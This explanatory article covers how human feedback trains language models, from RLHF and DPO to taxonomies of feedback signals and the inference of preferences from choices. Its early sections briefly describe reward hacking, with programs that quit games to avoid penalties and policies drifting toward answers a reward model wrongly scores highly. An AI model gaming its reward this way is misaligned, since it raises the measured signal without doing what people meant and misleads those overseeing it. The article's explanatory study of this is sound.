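# Human feedback signals for aligning language models: explicit and implicit, scalar and textual, stored and live

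## How a human reaction changes a language model

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook (also called the RLHF Book), compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with fragments of what could be a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Developers call this further training post-training, and human feedback is one of its main ingredients.

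A feedback signal is anything a person does that developers record and use as evidence of what the model should do. People compare answers, rate them, click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write critiques, complain in the next message, edit the text, or stop reading. Some of these acts are judgments of the model, while others are done for other reasons and developers infer a judgment from them. Every signal must go through the same steps before it can change the model. A person acts on a preference, and software stores a record of the act. A translation step then turns the record into a form that a training algorithm can use. The algorithm computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the record, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

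Developers use human feedback because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward that a designer defines in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the variant that learns from people's feedback instead of an engineered reward, and traces it to work from 2011 on learning from preferences between behaviors. Its early uses were simulated robots and Atari games. Hand-written rewards had a poor record even there. Some game-playing programs, for example, quit early to avoid negative points. Raising the measured signal without doing what people meant it to measure is called reward hacking, and learned rewards are open to it too, as later sections describe.

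### One click and its record

Suppose a user asks a model for a three-sentence summary of a report, to send to a manager. The model returns five sentences, one of which contains a wrong figure. The user notices that the summary is too long but doesn't notice the error.

Suppose the interface also offers a second version, three sentences long, and the user clicks on that one. The user's preference had at least two parts: a summary short enough for the manager and figures the manager could rely on. The software stores the request, the two texts and which one the user clicked. The translation step labels the three-sentence text "preferred" and the five-sentence text "dispreferred", and treats the pair as evidence of how good each text is. Chat products collect choices like this from users, though Lambert reports that professional workforces produce most of the preference data behind the popular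 models. A paid labeler who reads someone else's request has to guess what that person wanted.

### The standard procedure

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Most later recipes descend from it. The original recipe is no longer current, but its parts still have the same names.

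The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is a first policy. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

The next step is to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would judge an answer. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that produces next-token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer together.

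The link between that number and a human choice is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the reward model currently gives the three-sentence summary a 2 and the five-sentence summary a 1, the predicted chance that a person picks the shorter one is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the choice the person made. The person clicked the short summary, so the loss is 0.31. It would have been 1.31 if they had clicked the long one. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the short summary's score up and the long one's down. Because the same weights score every text, one click also very slightly shifts the scores of summaries that nobody has compared.

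In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". It assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that disagreement is chance variation around it. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. Presumably some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from people wanting different things, but the formula does not distinguish between the two.

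The last stage is reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. For each prompt, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No person reads these answers. A reward model is worth building because it can use what it learned from a limited number of human comparisons to score any number of new texts. However, it scores each answer as a whole. If the policy writes another five-sentence summary with a bad figure in the fourth sentence, it gets a single score that doesn't show where the error is.

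The procedure worked well by the standards of 2022. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should only contain information from the source, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on demonstrations and comparisons can therefore improve accuracy as well as manner. However, these labelers were instructed to consider truthfulness, unlike a user reacting in a hurry.

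### Staying close to the starting model

The policy does not maximize the reward model's score alone. In the usual setup, each answer earns its score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times as probable loses 0.3 points of reward. The average log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty.

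*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty on drift. First, a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and a policy that drifts far enough will produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. For example, a reward model trained on many people's choices of three-sentence summaries over five-sentence ones might score a one-sentence summary higher still, although nobody asked for one. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

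The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. For the policy that best solves the penalized problem above, an answer's reward equals β times the log-ratio in the penalty, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so DPO replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the log-ratio. It then trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's.

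Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, so training can lower the loss while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. In the running example, the model could become much less likely to write the five-sentence summary and also somewhat less likely to write the three-sentence one that the user chose.

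### What has changed by 2026

RLHF used to be nearly all of post-training and is now one stage of it. The RLHF Book lists it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer (such as a mathematical result) without a model of human preferences. Recent recipes train several specialist models, then distill them into one. Kimi K3 used nine, by Lambert's account, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. OpenAI said it updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT through supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals "from a variety of sources".

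Human reactions can also be further from the trained model than the name RLHF suggests. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe from September, uses the term for reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, with no new human labels. Its developers ran an existing open reward model on prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, but used the dataset's preference labels only for an offline analysis, not for training. Any human judgment in that stage reached the policy through a reward model that other people had built earlier. The developers also subtracted a penalty proportional to the answer's length, so if a model from this recipe writes shorter summaries, that is partly because of a rule that engineers added by hand.

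A developer can often handle errors in length without any feedback. A program can count sentences and reject a response with five when the user asked for three. Checking the figure is harder, because the program would have to identify the matching number in the report.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model has also become less common. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning and that Kimi K3's recipe has none. The lecture's explanation is that verifiable rewards, which a program can check, are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models are. This gives little reason to drop the penalty when training on people's approval. DPO survives in simpler or distillation-heavy recipes such as Olmo 3's. Lambert thinks it leads to a solid model, but that laboratories with the engineering staff for reinforcement learning get higher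 peak performance from other methods.

### What the record leaves out

None of these changes recovers the reason for a user's choice, which is missing from the stored record. Suppose two users click on the same three-sentence summary, one after counting the sentences and the other after checking both summaries against the report and finding the wrong figure in the longer one. The software stores the same record for both. A training algorithm computes its result from that record, so it must return the same result for both, whether it is PPO, DPO or a future method. To tell the users apart, a developer could ask them why they chose the summary, collect other pairs, or assume an answer (for instance, that people who write to their managers always care most about the figures).

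More data of the same kind solves part of the problem. If many pairs differ in length but not accuracy, and many others differ in accuracy but not length, a reward model can learn how much each affects people's choices. This works for qualities that people notice. But if users notice neither wrong figures nor anything that tends to accompany them, they click the same way whether the figures are right or wrong, and more clicks add no information about accuracy.

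Comparisons also leave out the overall level of quality. Adding 100 to both summaries' scores leaves the Bradley-Terry probability at 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions predict the same choices if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so fixing the scores takes an extra constraint. The InstructGPT researchers supplied one by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. This omission is harmless for training, because all such reward functions lead to the same best policy under the penalized objective. But it matters to someone who wants to know whether the better summary was good enough to send. Lambert observes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer shown may be incorrect.

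Developers lose other information later, at the translation step, but they can recover it. In some early work, labelers marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, and the researchers kept only which answer was preferred before training the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers tick a box, as part of evaluation, when an answer contained made-up information, but trained their reward model on the rankings alone. These marks and ticks stay in the files, where a different loss function could use them, whereas the user who clicked on the shorter summary left no such record about the figure.

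## The dimensions along which feedback signals differ

The user's click on the shorter summary didn't record the reason for the choice, but a typed comment such as "too long" would have. Feedback signals differ in many such ways, and three distinctions come up throughout the research.

A signal is explicit if the person gives it in order to judge or instruct the model, as with a star rating or a written critique. It is implicit if developers infer it from something the person did for another purpose, such as copying an answer or rephrasing a question.

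A signal is scalar if the software records it as one number, which includes a plain yes or no. It is textual if the record is ordinary words, and researchers usually call this natural-language feedback. A user could give both kinds at once by rating a five-sentence summary two stars and writing "cut this to three sentences". Some records are neither numbers nor words. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded the mouse paths of 59 crowd workers as they read models' answers, and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. A model has to turn recordings like these into a score before they can be used in training.

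A signal is stored or live depending on how developers use it. Developers collect stored labels into a fixed dataset before training. Live signals come from people using the deployed model, and developers train on them while use continues. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system. A server runs the model and receives each new user message as evidence about the previous answer, while training updates the weights without making anyone wait. A developer could feed a thumbs-down into such a system or store it until training the next model.

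### Distinctions that change what a signal means

Giving the five-sentence summary two stars judges one text on its own, while choosing the shorter version judges one text against another. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people judging a single text have to supply their own standard and apply it consistently. In a comparison, the other text serves as the reference point. A comparison can be ordinal, showing only which answer is better, or cardinal, also showing by how much. A labeler who marks the shorter summary "much better" has made a cardinal comparison.

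Feedback can cover a whole answer or part of one. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, gives the example of a Portuguese sentence that means "The best food in the world is Portuguese" but is mistranslated as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". A score of 0.7 covers the whole sentence, while a translator marking individual errors would label "worst" a major accuracy error and "are" a minor fluency error. Detailed marks are easier to learn from because the algorithm doesn't have to work out which part led to the score, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that they are often tedious to give.

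Feedback also differs in whether the system asked for it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call solicited feedback reactive and volunteered feedback proactive. A developer who asks for ratings chooses which answers get them, but when users choose, the rated answers are an unrepresentative sample. Metz and colleagues suggest that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down tends to indicate a very good or very bad response, and that developers should consider how often a given user gives one. They add that developers can sometimes interpret silence as agreement. However, a user may also be silent because they had to leave.

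Feedback can be evaluative, indicating how good an answer was, or directive, indicating how it should change, or both. "Thanks, looks good" is purely evaluative, while Wang, Chen and colleagues give "You should have checked the file first" as an example of both. In their system, a model scores each user reply several times as +1, −1 or 0, and the majority score becomes the reward. The system separately checks whether the reply contains a meaningful correction and writes a short hint only if it does. Every scored turn therefore provides evaluative information, but only some provide directive information. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) makes similar distinctions among shoppers' replies, with categories that include rejection with no direction for improvement and comparison among products, which reveals finer preferences.

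Finally, people can give feedback on something they have seen or on something they imagine. Ratings and thumbs apply to existing texts, while a user who writes "always check the figures against the report" is talking about summaries that the model hasn't written yet. Metz and colleagues expect imagined feedback to vary more between occasions, because the person is choosing from a vast range of possibilities. In the running example, though, imagined feedback has an advantage, because a general rule about figures covers the wrong figure even if the user doesn't know it is there.

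### Two published schemes

Metz and colleagues classified feedback for any learning agent, using a text generator and a household robot as examples. They started with 18 papers on natural-language feedback, from which they identified five types of feedback and a list of candidate dimensions. After adding 22 papers on reinforcement learning, they had six dimensions and seven quality criteria. They then searched by keyword for work published between 2008 and 2024, and their final survey of 141 papers produced nine dimensions. Four contributors held the main discussions, and six outside experts joined one open session. The team later tested the framework by building software around it and interviewing experts.

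Kaufmann and colleagues use six attributes. They started from an earlier version of the Metz framework and changed some terms, so agreement between the two schemes does not independently confirm either. Some of the matches between rows below are approximate, especially for involvement, which covers whether the person watches the behavior, produces it, or shares in producing it.

| What the dimension describes | Metz and colleagues | Kaufmann and colleagues |
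| --- | --- | --- |
| What the person meant to do | Intent | Intent |
| How directly or deliberately they expressed it | Expression form | Explicitness |
| Whether the system asked | Engagement | – |
| One item judged alone, or several together | Target relation | Arity |
| Particular behavior, or features of it | Content level | Abstraction |
| Something seen, or something imagined | Target actuality | Involvement |
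| How much of the behavior it covers | Temporal granularity | Granularity |
| How many values the person can choose from | Choice set size | – |
| Sole source of reward, or one of several | Exclusivity | – |

Kaufmann and colleagues then use their attributes to describe 11 classes of feedback in a table. Seven are "primary", meaning a developer could train a reward model on that class alone: critique, comparisons, judgments of progress within one episode, partial reward functions, social behavior such as facial reactions, improvements, and natural language. Emergency stops and labels of importance can only supplement a primary class. The last two classes help a model learn which features of behavior matter before it learns a reward. The survey is mostly about control tasks such as robotics, so some of these classes are hard to picture for a chatbot. It leaves demonstrations out of the table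 because people usually give them before training starts, whereas Metz and colleagues include them.

The Metz scheme has seven criteria for the quality of feedback. The person giving it needs expressiveness (the ability to say what they mean) and ease. The system collecting it needs definiteness (roughly, clarity about what was measured and how uncertain the measurement is) and context independence. The model needs precision (the same person would give the same feedback again), unbiasedness and informativeness. These criteria conflict with each other. Based on the literature and not on an experiment of their own, Metz and colleagues expect comparisons and rankings of observed behavior to be the most consistent kind of feedback. But a choice between two summaries gives the user almost no room to explain what was wrong.

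In both schemes, the intent of feedback partly overlaps with whether it is explicit or implicit. Metz and colleagues say that feedback given without intention is implicit by definition. Kaufmann and colleagues say that implicit feedback generally has "literal" intent, meaning that the person is pursuing a goal and not trying to teach. Neither scheme has a separate dimension for whether feedback is stored or used live, or for whether it consists of numbers or words.

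Other surveys classify feedback mainly by format, such as numbers or words. Fernandes and colleagues divide it into numerical scores, rankings, natural language and other formats, including scores on several aspects and corrections to the text. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) lists ordinal, cardinal and linguistic feedback as the three main forms. It divides linguistic feedback into prescriptive feedback, which supplies an edited or rewritten answer, and descriptive feedback, which comments on the answer. Source, granularity and whether the feedback covers one turn or many are separate dimensions.

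The 2026 survey also analyzes HelpSteer3, a public dataset, to measure how much each format helps to recover the annotators' overall preference between answers. Binary choices alone carried most of the necessary information, and scores and comments added only a little. This is only weak evidence against comments, since the quantity to recover was itself a preference. The survey similarly notes that a format's usefulness depends on what the developer wants to learn, and that a binary label isn't enough to locate the faulty step in a chain of reasoning.

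### Conflicting uses of "implicit"

"Implicit" is the most confusing term in this literature. Metz and colleagues introduce the distinction between explicit and implicit feedback as whether a person gives the feedback deliberately, but they formally define it by whether software can use the recorded feedback without interpreting it. Under the formal definition, a button press is explicit, while natural language is implicit, like gestures and brain signals, because a model must interpret it. A person who tells a robot "I was not satisfied with the behavior" is therefore giving implicit feedback, even though the remark is deliberate. The simplest model for interpreting such remarks is a sentiment classifier that turns each one into −1, 0 or +1. It would reduce "Too long" to −1, losing the information that length was the problem.

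Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit feedback by purpose. Feedback is implicit when it is a side effect of actions taken for other reasons. Their table lists natural language as explicit, because people use it deliberately to convey what they want, and emergency stops as implicit, because people use them to stop the robot rather than to give feedback.

Neither usage explains why *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes a heart that users deliberately select under an answer as "implicit binary feedback". *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also groups "liking" with copying and sharing. Both papers may treat these acts as implicit because they happen during ordinary use, with no annotator involved. The 2026 format survey makes roughly the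 same distinction, between annotations that people provide and behavior that reveals preferences indirectly.

Papers disagree most plainly about whether users' replies in conversation count as explicit or implicit feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts remarks such as "that's wrong", thanks, and repeated requests into five categories. It calls all of these explicit and keeps "implicit" for cases like a user who silently moves on to the next question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) adopts the same five categories but calls them implicit. Two figures that could easily seem to describe different phenomena therefore count the same kind of remark in different ways: about 30% of chats contain explicit feedback, and implicit feedback makes up more than half of users' later messages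 in long conversations.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses "implicit" in yet another sense, to describe options that the person isn't shown. For example, someone who switches off a robot has implicitly chosen against leaving it on. The paper also separates information that people communicate on purpose from information that they "leak", which is much closer to the distinction that Kaufmann and colleagues draw.

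"Explicit" and "implicit" are better defined by a signal's purpose, mainly because the other distinctions already have names. "Scalar" and "textual" largely capture whether a record needs interpreting, and "solicited" and "volunteered" capture whether the system asked for it. Under these definitions, Meta's heart is explicit, scalar and volunteered, and a critique that a developer commissions is explicit, textual and solicited.

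A complaint in the user's next message, such as "I asked for three sentences", is the hardest case to classify. It does instruct the model, in a sense, but the user writes it to get a usable summary for the manager. A developer who treats it as a judgment of the first answer is inferring that judgment, so the feedback is implicit, even though the Kaufmann table lists natural language as explicit. A user who knows that the product learns from replies might want both to get a usable summary and to teach the model, and the definition doesn't settle that case.

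Developers cannot always tell from the log whether a user meant to give feedback. Suppose the interface asks which of two summaries is better and the user clicks on the short one. The click is explicit feedback if the user is answering the question and implicit if they only want to open the version they plan to send, but the stored record could be identical in both cases. The difference can matter for interpretation because, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, people who are trying to teach a system may act differently from people who are getting on with a task. A user answering the question might consider what makes a good summary in general, while a user in a hurry to send one to their manager is thinking about that manager.

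### Eight reactions to one summary

The table classifies eight things the user might do after receiving the five-sentence summary with the wrong figure. All eight concern a text the user has seen, though the edit also supplies one the user had to imagine.

| Reaction | Explicit or implicit | Scalar or textual | Alone or against another text | Whole or part | Solicited or volunteered | Evaluative or directive |
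| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison: asked which version is better, picks the three-sentence one | Explicit | Scalar | Against another | Whole | Solicited | Evaluative |
| Star rating: gives two stars when a pop-up asks | Explicit | Scalar | Alone | Whole | Solicited | Evaluative |
| Thumb: presses thumbs-down unprompted | Explicit | Scalar | Alone | Whole | Volunteered | Evaluative |
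| Critique: writes "too long, should be three sentences" in a box that asks for comments | Explicit | Textual | Alone | Whole | Solicited | Both |
| Follow-up complaint: types "too long, I asked for three sentences" as the next message | Implicit | Textual | Alone | Whole | Volunteered | Both |
| Edit: deletes two sentences before sending | Implicit | Textual | Against the original | Part | Volunteered | Mainly directive |
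| Copying: pastes the summary into an email | Implicit | Scalar | Alone | Whole | Volunteered | Evaluative |
| Leaving: closes the window without replying | Implicit | Scalar | Alone | Whole | Volunteered | Evaluative at most |

How some feedback signals are classified depends on the setting. An editor whom a developer pays to correct summaries gives explicit, solicited feedback, even if an ordinary user would delete the same sentences. A user who copies only the first three sentences of a summary gives feedback on that part.

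The table has no column for stored or live because any row could be either. When a system like the one in *OpenClaw-RL* trains on the follow-up complaint, the complaint is implicit, textual and live. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted similar replies from a dataset of a million logged conversations, so those labels were stored, but still implicit and textual. The critique contains nearly the same words as the complaint but is explicit. Copying is implicit like the complaint, but it provides only a yes or no. A signal's position on one of the three main dimensions therefore doesn't determine its position on the others. The additional distinctions are less independent. Every implicit row is also volunteered, and it is hard to see how a system could often solicit feedback from someone who is doing something else.

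None of the eight reactions identifies the wrong figure, because the user doesn't know about it. The edit removes it only if it happens to be in one of the deleted sentences. The reactions differ more in what they reveal about length. The user names the problem in the critique and the complaint. The edit shows a version that the user was willing to send. The comparison, the stars and the thumb could reflect a complaint about length or many other complaints. Copying can mislead, because it can count as approval of the whole summary, including both faults.

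Leaving is the most ambiguous signal, because satisfied and dissatisfied users both close the window. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* describes one remedy for conversations that end without a further reply, which is to record in the training data whether the shopper eventually bought something. A summary has no obvious equivalent of a purchase. The closest might be the manager's reaction, which the software has no access to.

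## How a signal becomes evidence about a preference

The eight reactions to the summary included clicks, typed words, an edit and a silence. To learn from all of them, a developer needs a common way to turn each into evidence about what the user wants. Jeon and colleagues proposed one called reward-rational choice. The learner (the program that infers preferences) treats every signal as a choice from a set of options. It assumes that the user usually picks a good option but sometimes doesn't, and works out which preferences would have made the choice likely.

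The developer has to supply two things. One is the choice set, meaning the options that the person supposedly chose among. The other is a grounding function, which maps each option to the behavior it stands for. It is necessary because rewards apply to things the model does, while pressing a button or typing "too long" is something the user does. The probability of a choice is then

P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(c))

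Here c is one option, P(c) is the probability that the person picks it, and r(c) is how much the person values the behavior that c stands for. If an option stands for several possible behaviors, r(c) is their average reward. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get a probability, the learner divides exp(β · r(c)) by its sum over every option in the choice set, so P(c) also depends on the other options.

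The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to pick the best option. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick worse options. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use.

Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula, assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. The formula above is the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to this, with a larger shortfall giving a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the formula as a default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

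### Five signals in the same form

The original examples are mostly robots moving through a space. The table adapts five of them to the summary.

| Signal | Choice set | What each option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two summaries on the screen | That summary |
| Approval | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up: the summary the model wrote. Down: the summary the user expected |
| Correction | Every edit the user could have made | The summary as it would read after that edit |
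| Switching off | Stopping the model or letting it finish | Stop: the text so far. Continue: the full summary |
| Language | Every instruction the user could have typed | Any summary that satisfies the instruction, all equally likely |

Comparisons are easier to interpret than approval because the developer can see the options and doesn't have to infer what they represent. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner relative to what they expected of it, so treating every thumbs-up as +1 and every thumbs-down as −1 may misrepresent what users mean. On this interpretation, a thumbs-down means that the user expected something better, but the developer never sees what that was. A user with low expectations might approve the same summary that another user rejects.

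To learn from a correction, a developer must decide how broadly it applies. When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, one grounding function spreads the push smoothly over the rest of the movement. Similarly, a user who deletes two sentences from a summary might object to those sentences or to long summaries in general.

If the user switches the model off during the fourth sentence of a summary, the learner can infer that the user preferred the unfinished text to the complete one.

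With language, considering the choice set keeps the learner from interpreting instructions too literally. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. Likewise, a blank reply satisfies "no more than three sentences", but a learner that considers the other instructions the user could have given will infer that the user probably didn't want one. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and the formula is equivalent to a standard model of it.

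### One update, with numbers

Suppose a developer has two hypotheses about a user, "wants short" and "wants thorough", and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. Each hypothesis assigns a reward of 1 to the answer it favors and 0 to the other, and β is 2. The user sees a long answer and a short one and chooses the long one.

If the user wants thorough answers, the probability of this choice is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or 0.88. If they want short ones, it is 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Both hypotheses started at 0.5, so the probability of "wants thorough" rises to 0.88.

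Now suppose the user never sees the short answer and can only accept the long one or go without an answer, which has a reward of −2 under both hypotheses. Someone who wants thorough answers accepts with probability 0.998, and someone who wants short ones accepts with probability 0.982. Because both would almost always accept, acceptance provides almost no evidence about the preferred length and leaves the probability that the user wants thorough answers at about 0.50.

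A developer who wrongly assumes that the short answer was available will still compute 0.88, even though the user expressed no such preference. The error comes from the wrong choice set, and more data of the same kind makes it worse. After five acceptances, treated as independent, the developer's probability for "wants thorough" is above 0.9999, when the correct figure is 0.52.

### When the choice set is wrong

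Jeon and colleagues warn that a developer can easily get an unseen choice set wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the consequences. In its opening example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

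A choice can be misleading evidence of a preference when the user overlooks an error. Suppose a user chooses between two summaries of equal length, one better written and the other accurate, and picks the better-written one without checking its figures, one of which is wrong. A learner that assumes the user weighed everything on the screen will infer that they care more about style than accuracy. A log of the displayed answers doesn't prevent this mistake, because it doesn't record which differences the user noticed.

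Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of error in the choice set, using four small grid worlds. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and a simulated robot inferred the person's preferences, once with the correct choice set and once with a wrong one. The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot lost by using the wrong set. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, because the robot's belief often didn't change enough to alter its route.

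The averages differed much more. Regret averaged 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could choose the best option and also didn't know about some of the options the person had. It averaged 0.23 when the robot made only the first mistake. In the worst cases, the person picked the best of several bad routes, which was the worst route in the robot's assumed set, so the robot concluded the opposite of what the person preferred.

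If the user wants short answers, the invented preference for thoroughness is an error of this worst kind. The long answer is then the worse of the two options in the developer's assumed choice set, which omits "no answer". Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set to make such reversals less common, but adding "no answer" here leaves the result at 0.88, because the learner still treats the short answer as one the user turned down. The developer has to remove the short answer from the set, which requires knowing what the user was shown.

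### Capacity and information

Even with the right choice set, some signals can reveal more information than others. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A record with n possible values has a capacity of log₂(n) bits, so a binary label holds at most 1 bit and a five-point rating at most 2.32. Four answers can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking of them holds at most 4.58 bits.

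The information that a signal provides about a preference is the average amount by which it reduces the learner's uncertainty, and this is often far below its capacity. Suppose two preferences are equally likely, and a binary label matches the true one 75% of the time. The uncertainty left after seeing the label is

−0.75 · log₂(0.75) − 0.25 · log₂(0.25) = 0.81 bits

so the label provides only 0.19. Even five such labels with independent errors provide less than one bit together. Similarly, a user who gives every answer five stars provides no information, although each rating could have held 2.32 bits.

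The amount of information in a choice also depends on the options offered. In the worked update, a choice between the long and short answers provides 0.47 bits of information on average about which one the user wants, while a choice between the long answer and nothing provides about 0.005 bits. Either choice could appear in the log as a single click. Jeon and colleagues suggest using expected information to decide which kind of feedback to request.

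Text can carry much more information than a click. Ten words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 could hold about 100 bits, but only the part that depends on the user's preference is evidence about it. One user may write "too long" and another "thanks, could you make this a bit shorter please?", and the difference may reflect their manners rather than what they want from a summary. If a user was equally likely to want short or thorough answers before commenting, the comment can provide at most one bit about which they want.

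Textual feedback's extra capacity is useful when there are many possible preferences. If the user might want any length from one sentence to eight, all equally likely, then "make it three sentences" provides 3 bits, assuming they mean it. A thumbs-down provides at most 1 bit. Neither shows how much the user cares about accurate figures, since the user hasn't noticed the error in them.

### Preferences and errors of judgment

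The update to 0.88 depended on the learner knowing that the user tends to choose well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a learner can infer without any such assumption. It describes a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behavior and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function.

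The choice formula gives a simple example, because β and r appear in it only as a product. A user with β = 2 who wants thorough answers will choose the long one 88% of the time. A user with β = −2 who wants short answers but tends to choose against that preference will choose the long one just as often. If the developer considers both values of β equally likely, seeing the user choose the long answer leaves the probability that they want thorough answers at 0.5, and further choices of the same kind never change it. Almost nobody believes that people consistently choose what they don't want, but the grounds for ruling it out have to come from something other than the clicks.

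A learner that prefers the simplest explanation of a person's behavior can still settle on an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do, or that they want exactly whatever they happen to do at each moment. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart with the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of what that function rewards. This counterpart predicts the same behavior and is about equally simple.

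They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to include many details about human biases. This part of the argument is weaker. Human behavior is very complicated, so a long explanation in terms of wants and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. But the mirror-image explanation would remain, and that is enough to show that simplicity alone can't settle the matter.

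The paper's appendix illustrates the problem with a poker hand. Alice holds strong cards, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. Her call could mean that she wants to win money and believes, from her cards, that she will. It could also mean that she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and believes from his confidence that he has the better hand. The paper adds that people could usually tell which explanation was right for a real person by watching her in different situations, but only because they already assume a great deal about what people want and how they reason.

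### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions to infer preferences, and that it can't get these from observation alone. Other researchers have tried to find assumptions that are believable and sufficient.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student wanted to meet the deadline but underestimated the work, and a model that allows only for random slips can't represent a consistent error like that. The paper first assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough to infer the person's goals, because someone could be consistently pursuing the opposite of their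 goals. The paper therefore also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" found in simulations that learning human biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the learner had to imitate human planning with a neural network, and the network's errors hurt the results more than learning the biases helped. The paper concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need both data and known facts about human biases.

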